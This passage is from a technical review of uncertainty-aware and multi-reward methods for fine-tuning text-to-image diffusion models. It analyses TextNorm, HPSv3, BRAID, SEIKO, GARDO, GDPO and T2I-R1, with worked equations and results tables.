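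They tested the method on TIA2, a benchmark of 27,500 images. It has 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each of 550 prompts, of which 100 are varied prompts from existing collections, 150 ask for one to six of the same object, and 300 ask for two different objects. An image counted as good if at least two of the three annotators said it matched the prompt, and 41.6 per cent of the images met this standard.

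The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a good image for a prompt scores higher than a bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares the two reward models with the full method, which normalises both and combines them.

| Prompts | How TextNorm combined the scores | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Mean with variance penalty | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
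| Counting | Mean with variance penalty | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects | Mean | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

Well-chosen wrong prompts raised PickScore's average over the whole benchmark from 0.764 to 0.780, but random ones lowered it to 0.641.

Kim and colleagues call the resulting rewards "confidence-calibrated", but they did not test whether the values match frequencies. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring the values, which lie between 0 and 1, would leave it unchanged. The values also depend on how many wrong prompts the method uses. An image that scores equally for the right prompt and every wrong one has a TextNorm value of 0.25 with three wrong prompts and 0.10 with nine, although the reward model's uncertainty about the image is no greater.

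The variance penalty, which works like that of Coste and colleagues, is a separate measure of uncertainty. If the two normalised scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is

$$\frac{(0.9-0.7)^2+(0.5-0.7)^2}{2} = 0.04$$

If two reward models give an image scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so with a penalty weight of 1 the combined reward is 0.66. Averaging lowers the higher score by 0.2, and the penalty takes off only another 0.04. If both models wrongly give the image 0.9, the variance is zero and the reward stays at 0.9, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that both models share.

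The study also does not show that the variance is larger where the combined score is wrong. Kim and colleagues did not report results for both the plain mean and the penalised mean on the same prompts, so the benefit of the penalty itself is unknown. PickScore and ImageReward were trained on different people's choices, so they may disagree about an image for reasons unrelated to error.

They tuned the temperature and the penalty weight lightly on TIA2, so the scores on that benchmark are probably somewhat too favourable. The fine-tuning experiments used 30 prompts from the same benchmark, but people judged newly generated images.

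For those experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator made 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest rewards, weighted by reward. In reinforcement learning, it trained with DDPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. They also used the reward model to choose which saved version of the generator to keep. They chose the version with the most images scoring higher than the original generator's, taking the earliest if several tied. A better reward model could therefore improve both the training and the choice of when to stop it.

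Three annotators then compared 60 sets of four images from each generator. After supervised fine-tuning, they judged the generator trained with TextNorm to be the better match to the prompt about twice as often as the worse one, whether they compared it with the original generator or with one trained on ImageReward or PickScore. Its image quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, the gain in match with the prompt was larger, but image quality fell.

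Kim and colleagues suspect that this happened because they used labels from TIA2 for tuning, and its annotators had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts. The formula may also have contributed, since it cancels any reward for quality that does not depend on the prompt. Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly than supervised fine-tuning, so it could reduce quality more for the same kind of gain.

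### Image reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Some newer image reward models produce an uncertainty estimate from a single network. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained a vision-language model to output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image. They treat the true score as a draw from a normal distribution with these values, and average the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores of both images. If $\sigma$ denotes the standard deviation, the result is approximately

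$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\pi(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/8}}$$

A two-point lead normally gives an image an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. If each score has a variance of 4, the chance falls to about 73 per cent, but the image with the higher mean score is still the favourite.

This design is meant to handle inconsistent labels, and it improved accuracy over an ordinary ranking loss on all four test sets, by between 0.1 points on HPDv2 and 2.2 on PickScore's test set. These figures show that the loss helps training, but not that $\sigma$ is larger on images the model misjudges. The choice of training data may also limit what $\sigma$ can capture. For the part of the dataset that hired annotators labelled, Ma, Shui and colleagues trained only on pairs with more than 95 per cent annotator confidence, which removes most of the pairs that people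 find hard to judge.

An estimate of this kind mainly reflects how unpredictable the labels are for images like those in the training data, whereas an ensemble's spread is meant to show what the data have left undetermined. On an unfamiliar image, the same network extrapolates both the score and the predicted $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ may be as wrong as the score.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, tested such an estimate more directly. Their reward model, SURE-LRM, extends DiNa-LRM, which assigns the same uncertainty to all images at a given noise level. SURE-LRM adds a variance that depends on the image and the prompt. For a preferred image with mean score $\mu_+$ and variance $v_+$, and a rejected image with $\mu_-$ and $v_-$, the predicted probability of the human choice is

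$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sqrt{v_++v_-}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the model ranks a pair correctly, training lowers the variances to make the prediction more confident. When it ranks a pair wrongly, training raises them, which moves the prediction towards 50 per cent. The model could use this to excuse every mistake, so Li and colleagues also penalise large variances. Without that penalty, average accuracy on four image benchmarks fell from 73.5 to 68.7 per cent.

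A single label constrains only the sum of the two variances, so the model has to learn which image is the uncertain one from patterns across many pairs.

On 2,000 pairs, the learned part of the variance was 24 per cent higher on average when the model was wrong. Using it to detect wrong rankings gave an AUROC of 0.69. Accuracy was 79.4 per cent overall and 90.1 per cent on the half of the pairs with the lowest variance, which implies 68.7 per cent on the other half. The variance also tended to be lower where people were more confident in their choice, with a rank correlation of about −0.80 in one test condition.

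This is the most direct evidence that an image reward model's uncertainty estimate can track error. However, the model had already seen these pairs in training, so Li and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic on familiar data rather than a test of calibration on new data. A small difference between two mean scores also suggests that the model's preference is doubtful, and the comparison does not establish how much information the predicted variance adds.

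The probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image is good can also serve as an uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trains this probability on preference pairs and calls the procedure uncertainty calibration. A model trained this way kept more of its ability to reason about images than one with an ordinary scoring head, but it predicted human preferences less accurately.

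The training formula may partly explain the lower accuracy. It applies the Bradley–Terry function to the difference between two probabilities of "Yes", and that difference cannot exceed 1. The predicted chance of a preference therefore cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 per cent, even for a pair on which all raters agree.

The main texts of the TextNorm, HPSv3 and SURE-LRM papers contain no reliability curve. They also do not measure whether the uncertainty estimates track error on images from a generator fine-tuned against the reward model. Li and colleagues leave calibration on such shifted data to future work.

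## Using disagreement in the training objective

Fine-tuning can subtract an ensemble's disagreement from the reward, add it to the reward, or use it to decide which images receive a KL penalty.

Suppose an ensemble gives image A a mean score of 7.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and image B a mean score of 7.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. A has the higher mean, but subtracting the uncertainty gives A 6.5 and B 6.9, so B ranks higher. Adding the uncertainty gives A 8.5 and B 7.1, which widens A's lead. The third method, gating, changes neither score and keeps the generator close to its reference model only on images with high uncertainty, such as A.

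### Subtracting uncertainty

Subtraction suits a developer who has a fixed set of scored images and no way to get more scores. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, propose a method for this case called BRAID. It trains the generator $p$ on

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r(x)-\hat g(x)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

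where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\hat g$ its estimated uncertainty and $p_{\text{pre}}$ the original generator. The optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\exp\big((\hat r(x)-\hat g(x))/\alpha\big)$. If the original generator makes A and B equally often and $\alpha = 1$, training on $\hat r$ alone would make A about 1.65 times as likely as B. BRAID makes B about 1.49 times as likely as A.

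The KL penalty limits the generator to pictures the original could plausibly have made, and the uncertainty penalty also limits it to pictures like those in the scored data. If those data contain only photographs, the KL penalty may still allow a watercolour because it is natural for the original generator, but the reward model has little basis for scoring it.

BRAID has two versions, which estimate uncertainty differently. The bootstrap version trains several reward models on resampled data and uses their lowest score in place of $\hat r - \hat g$. If four models score an image 7.9, 7.7, 7.6 and 6.8, the reward is 6.8, which implies a penalty of 0.7 from their mean of 7.5. Coste and colleagues' minimum and TextNorm's variance penalty also lower the reward when models disagree. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of four scores is on average $1.03\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ below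 the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each model's error and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors. The penalty therefore shrinks as the models share more of their error.

The other version measures how unfamiliar an image is. For a reward model that is linear in some features $\phi$, such as the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, the uncertainty is

$$\hat g(x) = c\,\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)}, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_j \phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$$

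where the sum runs over the scored images and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If $n$ scored images have exactly the same features as the new one, scaled to length 1, and the others have unrelated features, this equals $c/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. Four times as many such images roughly halve the uncertainty. The formula uses no scores, so it can be large even for an image on which all the members of an ensemble would agree.

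### The guarantee behind pessimism

Uehara and colleagues prove that pessimism is safe if the uncertainty is an honest bound, meaning that $|\hat r(x)-r(x)| \le \hat g(x)$ for the true reward $r$ and every image that the original generator could make. The pessimistic reward is then never too high. Let $J(p)$ be the true expected reward of a generator minus its KL penalty, and let $\hat J(p)$ be the same quantity computed with $\hat r-\hat g$. For the trained generator $\hat p$ and any alternative $\pi$,

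$$J(\hat p)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat p)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\hat g(x)]$$

The first step holds because the pessimistic reward is never higher than the true reward, and the second because $\hat p$ maximises $\hat J$. The third holds because the pessimistic reward is at most $2\hat g$ below the true reward. The trained generator is therefore nearly as good as any alternative whose images the scored data cover well. Training may miss a better generator whose images lie outside the data.

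A bootstrap minimum does not necessarily provide such a bound, because it is too high whenever every member overrates the image. If the errors of four members are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all four overrate one image in 16. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, all four overrate one image in five. Each error then behaves like $z_j - z_0$, where $z_0$ is common to all members, and all four are positive exactly when $z_0$ is the smallest of five independent draws. By the same argument, even 19 members would all overrate one image in 20.

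### BRAID's image experiment

For the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts such as "cat" and "dog". They took 255,490 images from AVA, an aesthetic-quality dataset, and replaced its human ratings with the LAION Aesthetic predictor's scores, which they treated as the ground truth. The bootstrap version used four small networks that took CLIP image vectors as input. These networks were simpler than the LAION predictor so that they could not fit it exactly.

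That choice makes the test realistic but breaks a condition of the theory. The theory gives a valid bound only if the reward model can represent the true reward. If all the networks are too simple in the same way, they may share errors that resampling does not reveal.

The LAION score does not depend on the prompt, so the final evaluation also used LLaVA to check whether each image contained the requested object, and images that did not scored zero. LLaVA made no errors in a comparison with human judgements on animal prompts. Both versions of BRAID scored higher than training on the plain learned reward with the same KL penalty, although the paper shows this comparison only in a bar chart.

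A separate table follows the plain-reward run through four saved versions of the generator.

| Generator | Mean score | Images without the requested object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| Saved version 1 | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Saved version 2 | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Saved version 3 | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Saved version 4 | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The zeros account for the whole decline. Among images that still contained the object, the mean was about 7.41 in version 3 and 7.27 in version 4, both above version 2. The generator had learned to make pictures that score highly on LAION Aesthetic regardless of the prompt, and the KL penalty did not prevent this.

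None of the four bootstrap members receives the prompt, so none can detect when a picture ignores it. Pessimism can lower such a picture's score only if the picture also looks unlike the scored images. An attractive, ordinary photograph of a lake would keep its high score even if the prompt asked for a dog.

The comparison did not include the plain mean of the four models, so the bootstrap version's gain may also come partly from having four models instead of one. The version based on unfamiliarity needs no ensemble, so it gives clearer evidence for pessimism itself. It beat all the baselines over a wide range of penalty strengths.

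Uehara and colleagues chose the penalty strength and the stopping point using a limited number of queries to the true score, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do. Such queries would also help plain training, by showing that it should stop at version 2. The experiment therefore does not measure how much pessimism protects a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

### Adding uncertainty

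The same group took the opposite approach in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Their method, SEIKO, is for a developer who can obtain true scores during training but must pay for each one, for example because people give them. It works in rounds:

1. The current generator makes a batch of images.
2. The developer obtains the true score of each image and adds it to the data.
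3. A reward model and its uncertainty estimate learn from all the scores so far.
4. The generator trains on the new reward model, without further queries.

In round $i$, the last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r_i(x)+\hat g_i(x)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{i-1}\big)$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the generator from the previous round. The optimum is

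$$p_i(x)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\hat r_i(x)+\hat g_i(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right) p_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\, p_{\text{pre}}(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The bootstrap version uses the highest score among the ensemble members instead of the lowest. A second version, named UCB after the upper confidence bound, adds the measure of unfamiliarity described above. The KL terms limit exploration to plausible pictures, because an image that the original generator could never make keeps a probability of zero, however large its bonus.

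### Why opposite signs can both be right

Whether to add or subtract uncertainty depends on whether the reward model's mistakes can be corrected later. Suppose image A, with a mean score of 7.5 and an uncertainty of 1.0, truly deserves 6.5. SEIKO makes images like A, obtains their true scores and lowers its estimate in the next round. BRAID has no next round, so a generator that learned to make A would keep making it. If A truly deserves 8.5, SEIKO discovers a better kind of image, but BRAID misses it because it favours B.

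The guarantees reflect the same difference. Let $J^+(p)$ be the objective computed with $\hat r+\hat g$. Leaving aside the KL term for the previous round, the argument for SEIKO is

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J^+(\pi)\ \le\ J^+(p_i)\ \le\ J(p_i) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}[\hat g_i(x)]$$

The possible loss now depends on the uncertainty about images from the trained generator $p_i$. These images receive true scores in the next round, which reduces that uncertainty. In BRAID's guarantee, the loss depends on the uncertainty about the alternative generator's images, and BRAID collects no new scores to reduce it. For a linear reward with $d$ features, Uehara and colleagues show that SEIKO's average loss over $K$ rounds shrinks as $d/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors.

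True scores can also reveal an error that all the members share, which the members' own scores cannot do, but only for images that the generator makes. If all the members underrate some kind of image, even their highest score for it will be low, and the generator may never produce it.

SEIKO's last update still adds the uncertainty, although no query follows it. A developer who plans to use the final generator could reasonably subtract the uncertainty in that update instead.

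### Results with a limited number of queries

In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues again used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and treated LAION Aesthetic as the true score. They allowed 15,360 queries in four rounds that doubled in size from 1,024 to 8,192. The results are mean scores minus a negligible KL term.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the true score | 6.13 |
| Greedy rounds | 6.24 |
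| One reward model, trained on the original generator's images | 7.22 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.77 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 8.17 |

The greedy method drops both SEIKO's bonus and the KL term that ties each round to the previous one, so its low score cannot be attributed to the missing bonus alone. The single reward model in the third row also had no bonus, yet it reached 7.22 without any scores for the images the generator made later in training. The missing KL term may well have hurt the greedy method more than the missing bonus did.

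In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran SEIKO and evaluated it on other measures as well as the training score. They compared it with their own method, SQDF, which uses the same two bonuses but trains the generator differently.

SQDF takes a noisy image from a store of earlier samples and denoises it by one step. A consistency model, a network that jumps from a noisy image to a clean one, then predicts the finished image. SQDF scores this prediction and backpropagates the gradient through the single denoising step. The reward for a step shrinks by 10 per cent for each step between it and the finished image. With 50 steps, the first counts about 0.6 per cent as much as the last.

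The table gives averages over three runs. Diversity is the mean distance between images in the features of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

| Method | LAION Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
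| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

SEIKO's bootstrap version came close to its original result, but its UCB version scored much lower than before and fell behind the bootstrap version, so the ranking of the two is not reliable. More importantly, SEIKO's images matched their prompts badly and resembled one another. The queries could not prevent this, because the score they returned also ignores the prompt and is high even for a beautiful but irrelevant picture.

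SQDF used the same bonuses and the same true score as SEIKO, but its images stayed varied and close to their prompts. Optimism alone therefore does not explain SEIKO's failure, and the way the generator learns from the reward seems to matter a great deal. The comparison does not include SQDF without a bonus, so it does not show how much optimism contributed to the high aesthetic scores.

### Penalising only suspect images

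GARDO (He et al.) leaves the reward unchanged and uses disagreement to decide which images receive the KL penalty. The paper argues that the penalty is useful only where the proxy reward is wrong. If the proxy reward ranks two images in the right order, training on it does no harm, and pulling the generator back towards a mediocre reference model only slows learning.

To find such images, GARDO compares the proxy reward with two auxiliary reward models, LAION Aesthetic and ImageReward. Each model gives an image a win rate $w$, the share of the batch that scores lower than that image. This puts all the models on a common scale. The suspicion score of image $x_i$ is

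$$U(x_i) = w\big(\tilde R(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big(w\big(\hat R_1(x_i)\big)+w\big(\hat R_2(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the auxiliary models. Suppose the proxy reward places an image above 95 per cent of the batch, while the auxiliary models place it above 30 and 20 per cent. Their mean is 0.25, so the suspicion score is 0.70.

Unlike a variance, this score leads to a penalty only when the proxy reward rates an image higher than the auxiliary models do. An image with a win rate of 0.25 under the proxy reward and a mean of 0.95 under the auxiliary models scores −0.70 and is not penalised, although the disagreement is as large as for a score of 0.70. This makes sense as a defence against reward hacking, because training moves towards images that the proxy reward overrates and away from those it underrates. The score also does not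 measure disagreement between the auxiliary models. Auxiliary win rates of 0.50 and 0 give the same score as 0.30 and 0.20, because both pairs have a mean of 0.25.

When the proxy reward measures spelling, an image gets a high suspicion score if it ranks far higher on spelling than on general appeal, even if its spelling score is correct. An example is a blurred, noisy picture with a correctly spelled shop sign.

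GARDO applies the KL penalty to the tenth of images with the highest suspicion scores, or two or three images in a group of 24 for one prompt. Because the cut-off is relative, the method penalises about a tenth of the batch even when all three models agree, and still only about a tenth when most of the batch exploits the proxy reward.

GARDO adjusts the share during training, multiplying it by 1.1 if the batch's average suspicion score is higher than every average from the last 20 rounds, and by 0.9 if it is lower than all of them. As printed, the formula for the score makes this average a poor measure of disagreement. In a batch of $B$ images without ties, every model's win rates average $(B-1)/(2B)$, so the suspicion scores average exactly zero. Only ties can move the average away from zero, as when many images render their text perfectly and share the top score. In practice the share stayed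 at around 10 per cent.

### The other parts of GARDO

Three further changes accompany the gate, and each can affect the results.

**Reference resets.** GARDO replaces the reference model with the current generator after at most 100 training steps, or earlier if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold. The penalty then measures only the distance from the latest reset. If each stage reached its optimum under a penalty on all images, the generator after $m$ stages would be

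$$p_m(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{pre}}(x)\exp\left(\frac{m\,r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Six stages with $\beta = 0.04$ would allow as much movement as one stage with a penalty of about 0.007. Real training stops short of each optimum, but the direction of the effect is the same.

GARDO's diversity term multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in the features of the image encoder DINOv3. A good image that differs from the others therefore counts for more than a good near-duplicate. Negative advantages are left unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

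He et al. also recommend not dividing advantages in GRPO by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this magnifies small scoring errors.

The gate leaves some images without a KL penalty, which would otherwise help keep them varied, so the diversity term is especially needed.

### Results on text rendering

The main experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO for 600 steps to render text correctly. HPSv3, PickScore and diversity were measured on four images for each of 200 DrawBench prompts. The table omits LAION Aesthetic and ImageReward because GARDO uses both during training.

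| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| No KL penalty, no division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 on all images, no division | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |

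Training without a penalty produced accurate text but lowered every measure of general quality, a clear case of reward hacking. GARDO reached almost the same text accuracy and kept HPSv3 at its starting level. Training with a plain KL penalty gave slightly better HPSv3 and PickScore results, but text accuracy improved more slowly. GARDO's advantage over the KL penalty is therefore faster learning at similar quality, with no evidence of better images.

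Comparing the rows separates some of the effects. Dropping the division by the standard deviation raised HPSv3 by 0.21, and the diversity term raised it by 0.53. The gate and the resets together account for the 0.90 increase from 8.32 to 9.22, if GARDO's own runs also omit the division. He and colleagues do not state this outright, and their pseudocode still refers to the formula that includes the division.

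Neither the main experiments nor the appendix separates the effect of the gate from that of the resets. They also omit a run that penalises a random tenth of the images, which would directly test whether disagreement is a good way to choose which images to penalise. This control matters because the gate reduces total regularisation. A penalty of 0.04 on a tenth of the images has an average weight of 0.004, less than half the 0.01 of the plain penalty on all images.

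A weaker plain penalty might therefore achieve a similar result. Linear interpolation between the runs with penalties of 0 and 0.01 gives an HPSv3 of about 8.58 at a text accuracy of 0.91. GARDO without the diversity term reached 9.22 at that accuracy, which suggests that the gate and resets help. But the real trade-off may be curved, and only a run with an intermediate penalty could settle the question.

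### Longer training and other tasks

With more training, quality also began to decline under GARDO. After 1,400 steps, text accuracy had risen to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51, slightly below its starting value.

The decline was larger when the generator trained on GenEval's object-detection score. After 2,000 steps, the generator scored 0.95 on the task both with GARDO and without a penalty, up from 0.63. HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 without a penalty, but only to 9.27 with GARDO. With the plain penalty of 0.01, HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but the task score reached only 0.81.

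He and colleagues also applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, a training algorithm that does not need the probabilities of individual denoising steps. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. With a plain penalty of 0.04, the same algorithm reached 0.72 in 400 steps. After 1,200 steps it reached 0.90, still below GARDO's score, and its HPSv3 had fallen from 11.51 to 10.04.

Another experiment tested whether weaker regularisation lets a generator learn something its reference model cannot do. The training prompts specified one to nine objects, and the test prompts ten or eleven. With ten objects, the original generator got 1 per cent of images right. A plain penalty of 0.04 raised this to 9 per cent, training without a penalty to 28 per cent and GARDO to 38 per cent. The gain over training without a penalty suggests that GARDO does more than loosen the KL constraint. This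 experiment did not test GARDO's parts separately either, so the gain may come from the diversity term.

The text and object rewards measure something different from what the auxiliary models measure. A run on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the proxy reward comes closer to an ensemble whose members share a target, because HPSv2 and ImageReward both estimate overall preference. GARDO again learned faster than training with a plain KL penalty and did better on held-out metrics, but the paper reports these results only as graphs.

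### Using the auxiliary models as rewards

Since GARDO already runs two auxiliary models, a developer could instead train on them directly. He and colleagues tested this with the sum

$$0.8\times\text{text accuracy} + 0.1\times\text{LAION Aesthetic} + 0.1\times\text{ImageReward}$$

and no KL penalty. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising conflicting rewards.

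The scales of the scores may explain part of the result. Text accuracy can vary by at most 1, so it can change the sum by at most 0.8. A two-point gain in LAION Aesthetic adds 0.2, as much as a gain of 0.25 in text accuracy. Text accuracy should therefore improve more slowly when the generator can also increase its reward by raising the aesthetic score. The comparison uses only one set of weights and reports only the text reward, so it does not show whether training on the sum produced better pictures.

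## Training on a sum of different rewards

The model that He and colleagues trained on the sum of three scores learned slowly, but summing scores is still the usual practice in image generation. DanceGRPO, for example, uses HPS and CLIP, and AR-GRPO uses those two plus an image-quality model and a vision-language model's judgement of realism.

One reason to combine rewards is that each can cover what another misses. A preference model may miss that an object is missing from the image, and an object detector does not measure beauty. The other reason is to resist reward hacking, because a shortcut that raises one score should lower another. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, this score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while the scores from two preference models,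 HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

Whether a sum stops a shortcut depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a change in the images raises the first score by $a$ and lowers the second by $b$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the sum still rises if

$$w_1 a > w_2 b$$

A larger $w_2$ can reverse this, but only if the second score falls at all.

### How scale decides the outcome

Suppose a preference model gives image A a score of 0.31 and image B 0.29, and an object detector gives A 0.4 and B 1.0. The raw sums are 0.71 for A and 1.29 for B, a difference of 0.58 in B's favour. If the developer first standardises each score, subtracting its mean over the two images and dividing by its standard deviation, the images tie, because A is as far above the mean on preference as it is below the mean on detection. Giving the raw preference score a weight of 30 would also produce a tie, because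 $30 \times 0.02 = 0.6$, which equals the difference in detection scores.

Neither answer is correct in itself. A preference difference of 0.02 counts for almost nothing in the raw sum. If the scores are standardised over two images, any difference, even 0.0001, counts as much as the largest difference the detector can give. How much beauty should count against a missing or misplaced object depends on what people want, which can't be determined from the spread of the scores.

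In a larger group of images, the score with the wider spread dominates the sum. If the two scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.02 for preference and 0.3 for detection, preference accounts for less than half a per cent of the sum's variance. But on prompts where the detector gives every image the same score, differences in preference alone determine the advantages, however small those differences are.

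### Normalising before or after the sum

Standard GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. For output $i$ and $K$ rewards, they compute

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group for each reward separately. A second normalisation, over the whole batch, keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards rises.

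The GDPO paper gives an example with two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, where one output fails both tests. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other output passes one test or both. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.) If the other output passes both, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, so passing both tests earns a stronger signal than passing one.

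Dropping the division by the standard deviation also separates these two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But with more outputs or rewards, it distinguishes far fewer combinations than GDPO does.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also describe three outputs, of which the first two pass only test 1 and the third passes only test 2. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, contrary to the paper's claim, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every output in a group.

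*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, extends the argument to continuous scores. If GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, two outputs with the same weighted sum always receive the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. The paper treats this as lost information, but if the weights express what the developer wants, outputs with equal sums are equally good and should receive equal advantages. Normalising each reward first in effect divides its weight $w_k$ by $\text{std}(r_k)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. If three images score 1.0 on detection and a fourth scores 0.9, the fourth receives the same standardised penalty as if it had scored 0.

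The evidence for GDPO comes from text tasks. In five runs on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, GDPO reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO. GRPO without the division matched GDPO on correctness but failed to learn the format. On mathematics problems, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) also normalises each reward separately, but for image generation, where its rewards include colour and rendered text. Without this separate normalisation, rewards with a larger scale or variance would dominate the others.

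Two problems remain after normalisation. The first is that one reward may be much easier to raise than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training then often concentrates on the easy reward, whatever the weights. Their solution is to count the easy reward only if the hard one has reached a threshold. For images, a beauty reward might count only once every requested object is present.

The second problem is that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. After normalisation, the covariance between the summed advantage and reward $k$ is $\sum_j w_j\rho_{jk}$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between two rewards, not between their errors. If HPS and PickScore have a correlation of 0.8, a detector is uncorrelated with both, and all three weights are 1, the covariance is 1.8 for each preference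 model and 1 for the detector. Adding a second preference model therefore shifts training towards beauty, even though the weights are equal.

### T2I-R1 and its four rewards

In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly that a sum of several rewards covers more aspects of an image and keeps the generator from hacking any one reward. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image patch by patch instead of by removing noise. The resulting model, T2I-R1, first writes a short plan of the image and then generates it, and GRPO trains both steps together.

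Its reward is the plain average of four scores:

- HPS, for overall preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- a model that answers questions about the image, for the presence and attributes of objects
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt

The detector score depends on the prompt. If the prompt gives a number of objects, the score is the share of object types with the right count. If it specifies a position, the score is

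$$0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{exist}}$$

where $R_{\text{exist}}$ is the share of requested objects that the detector finds. $R_{\text{spatial}}$ is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. In all other cases it is the overlap between the objects' bounding boxes. An image with both objects on the wrong sides therefore scores 0.4, like image A above. For other prompts, the score is just $R_{\text{exist}}$. None of these rules checks whether an object is well formed, so a bicycle with three wheels gets full marks if the detector still recognises a bicycle.

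T2I-R1 improved on Janus-Pro by 13 per cent on T2I-CompBench and 19 per cent on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. These gains do not isolate the benefit of combining rewards, because part of the improvement probably comes from the written plan, which helps the model work out, for example, that the flower of the country where Amsterdam is located is a tulip.

### One reward or two

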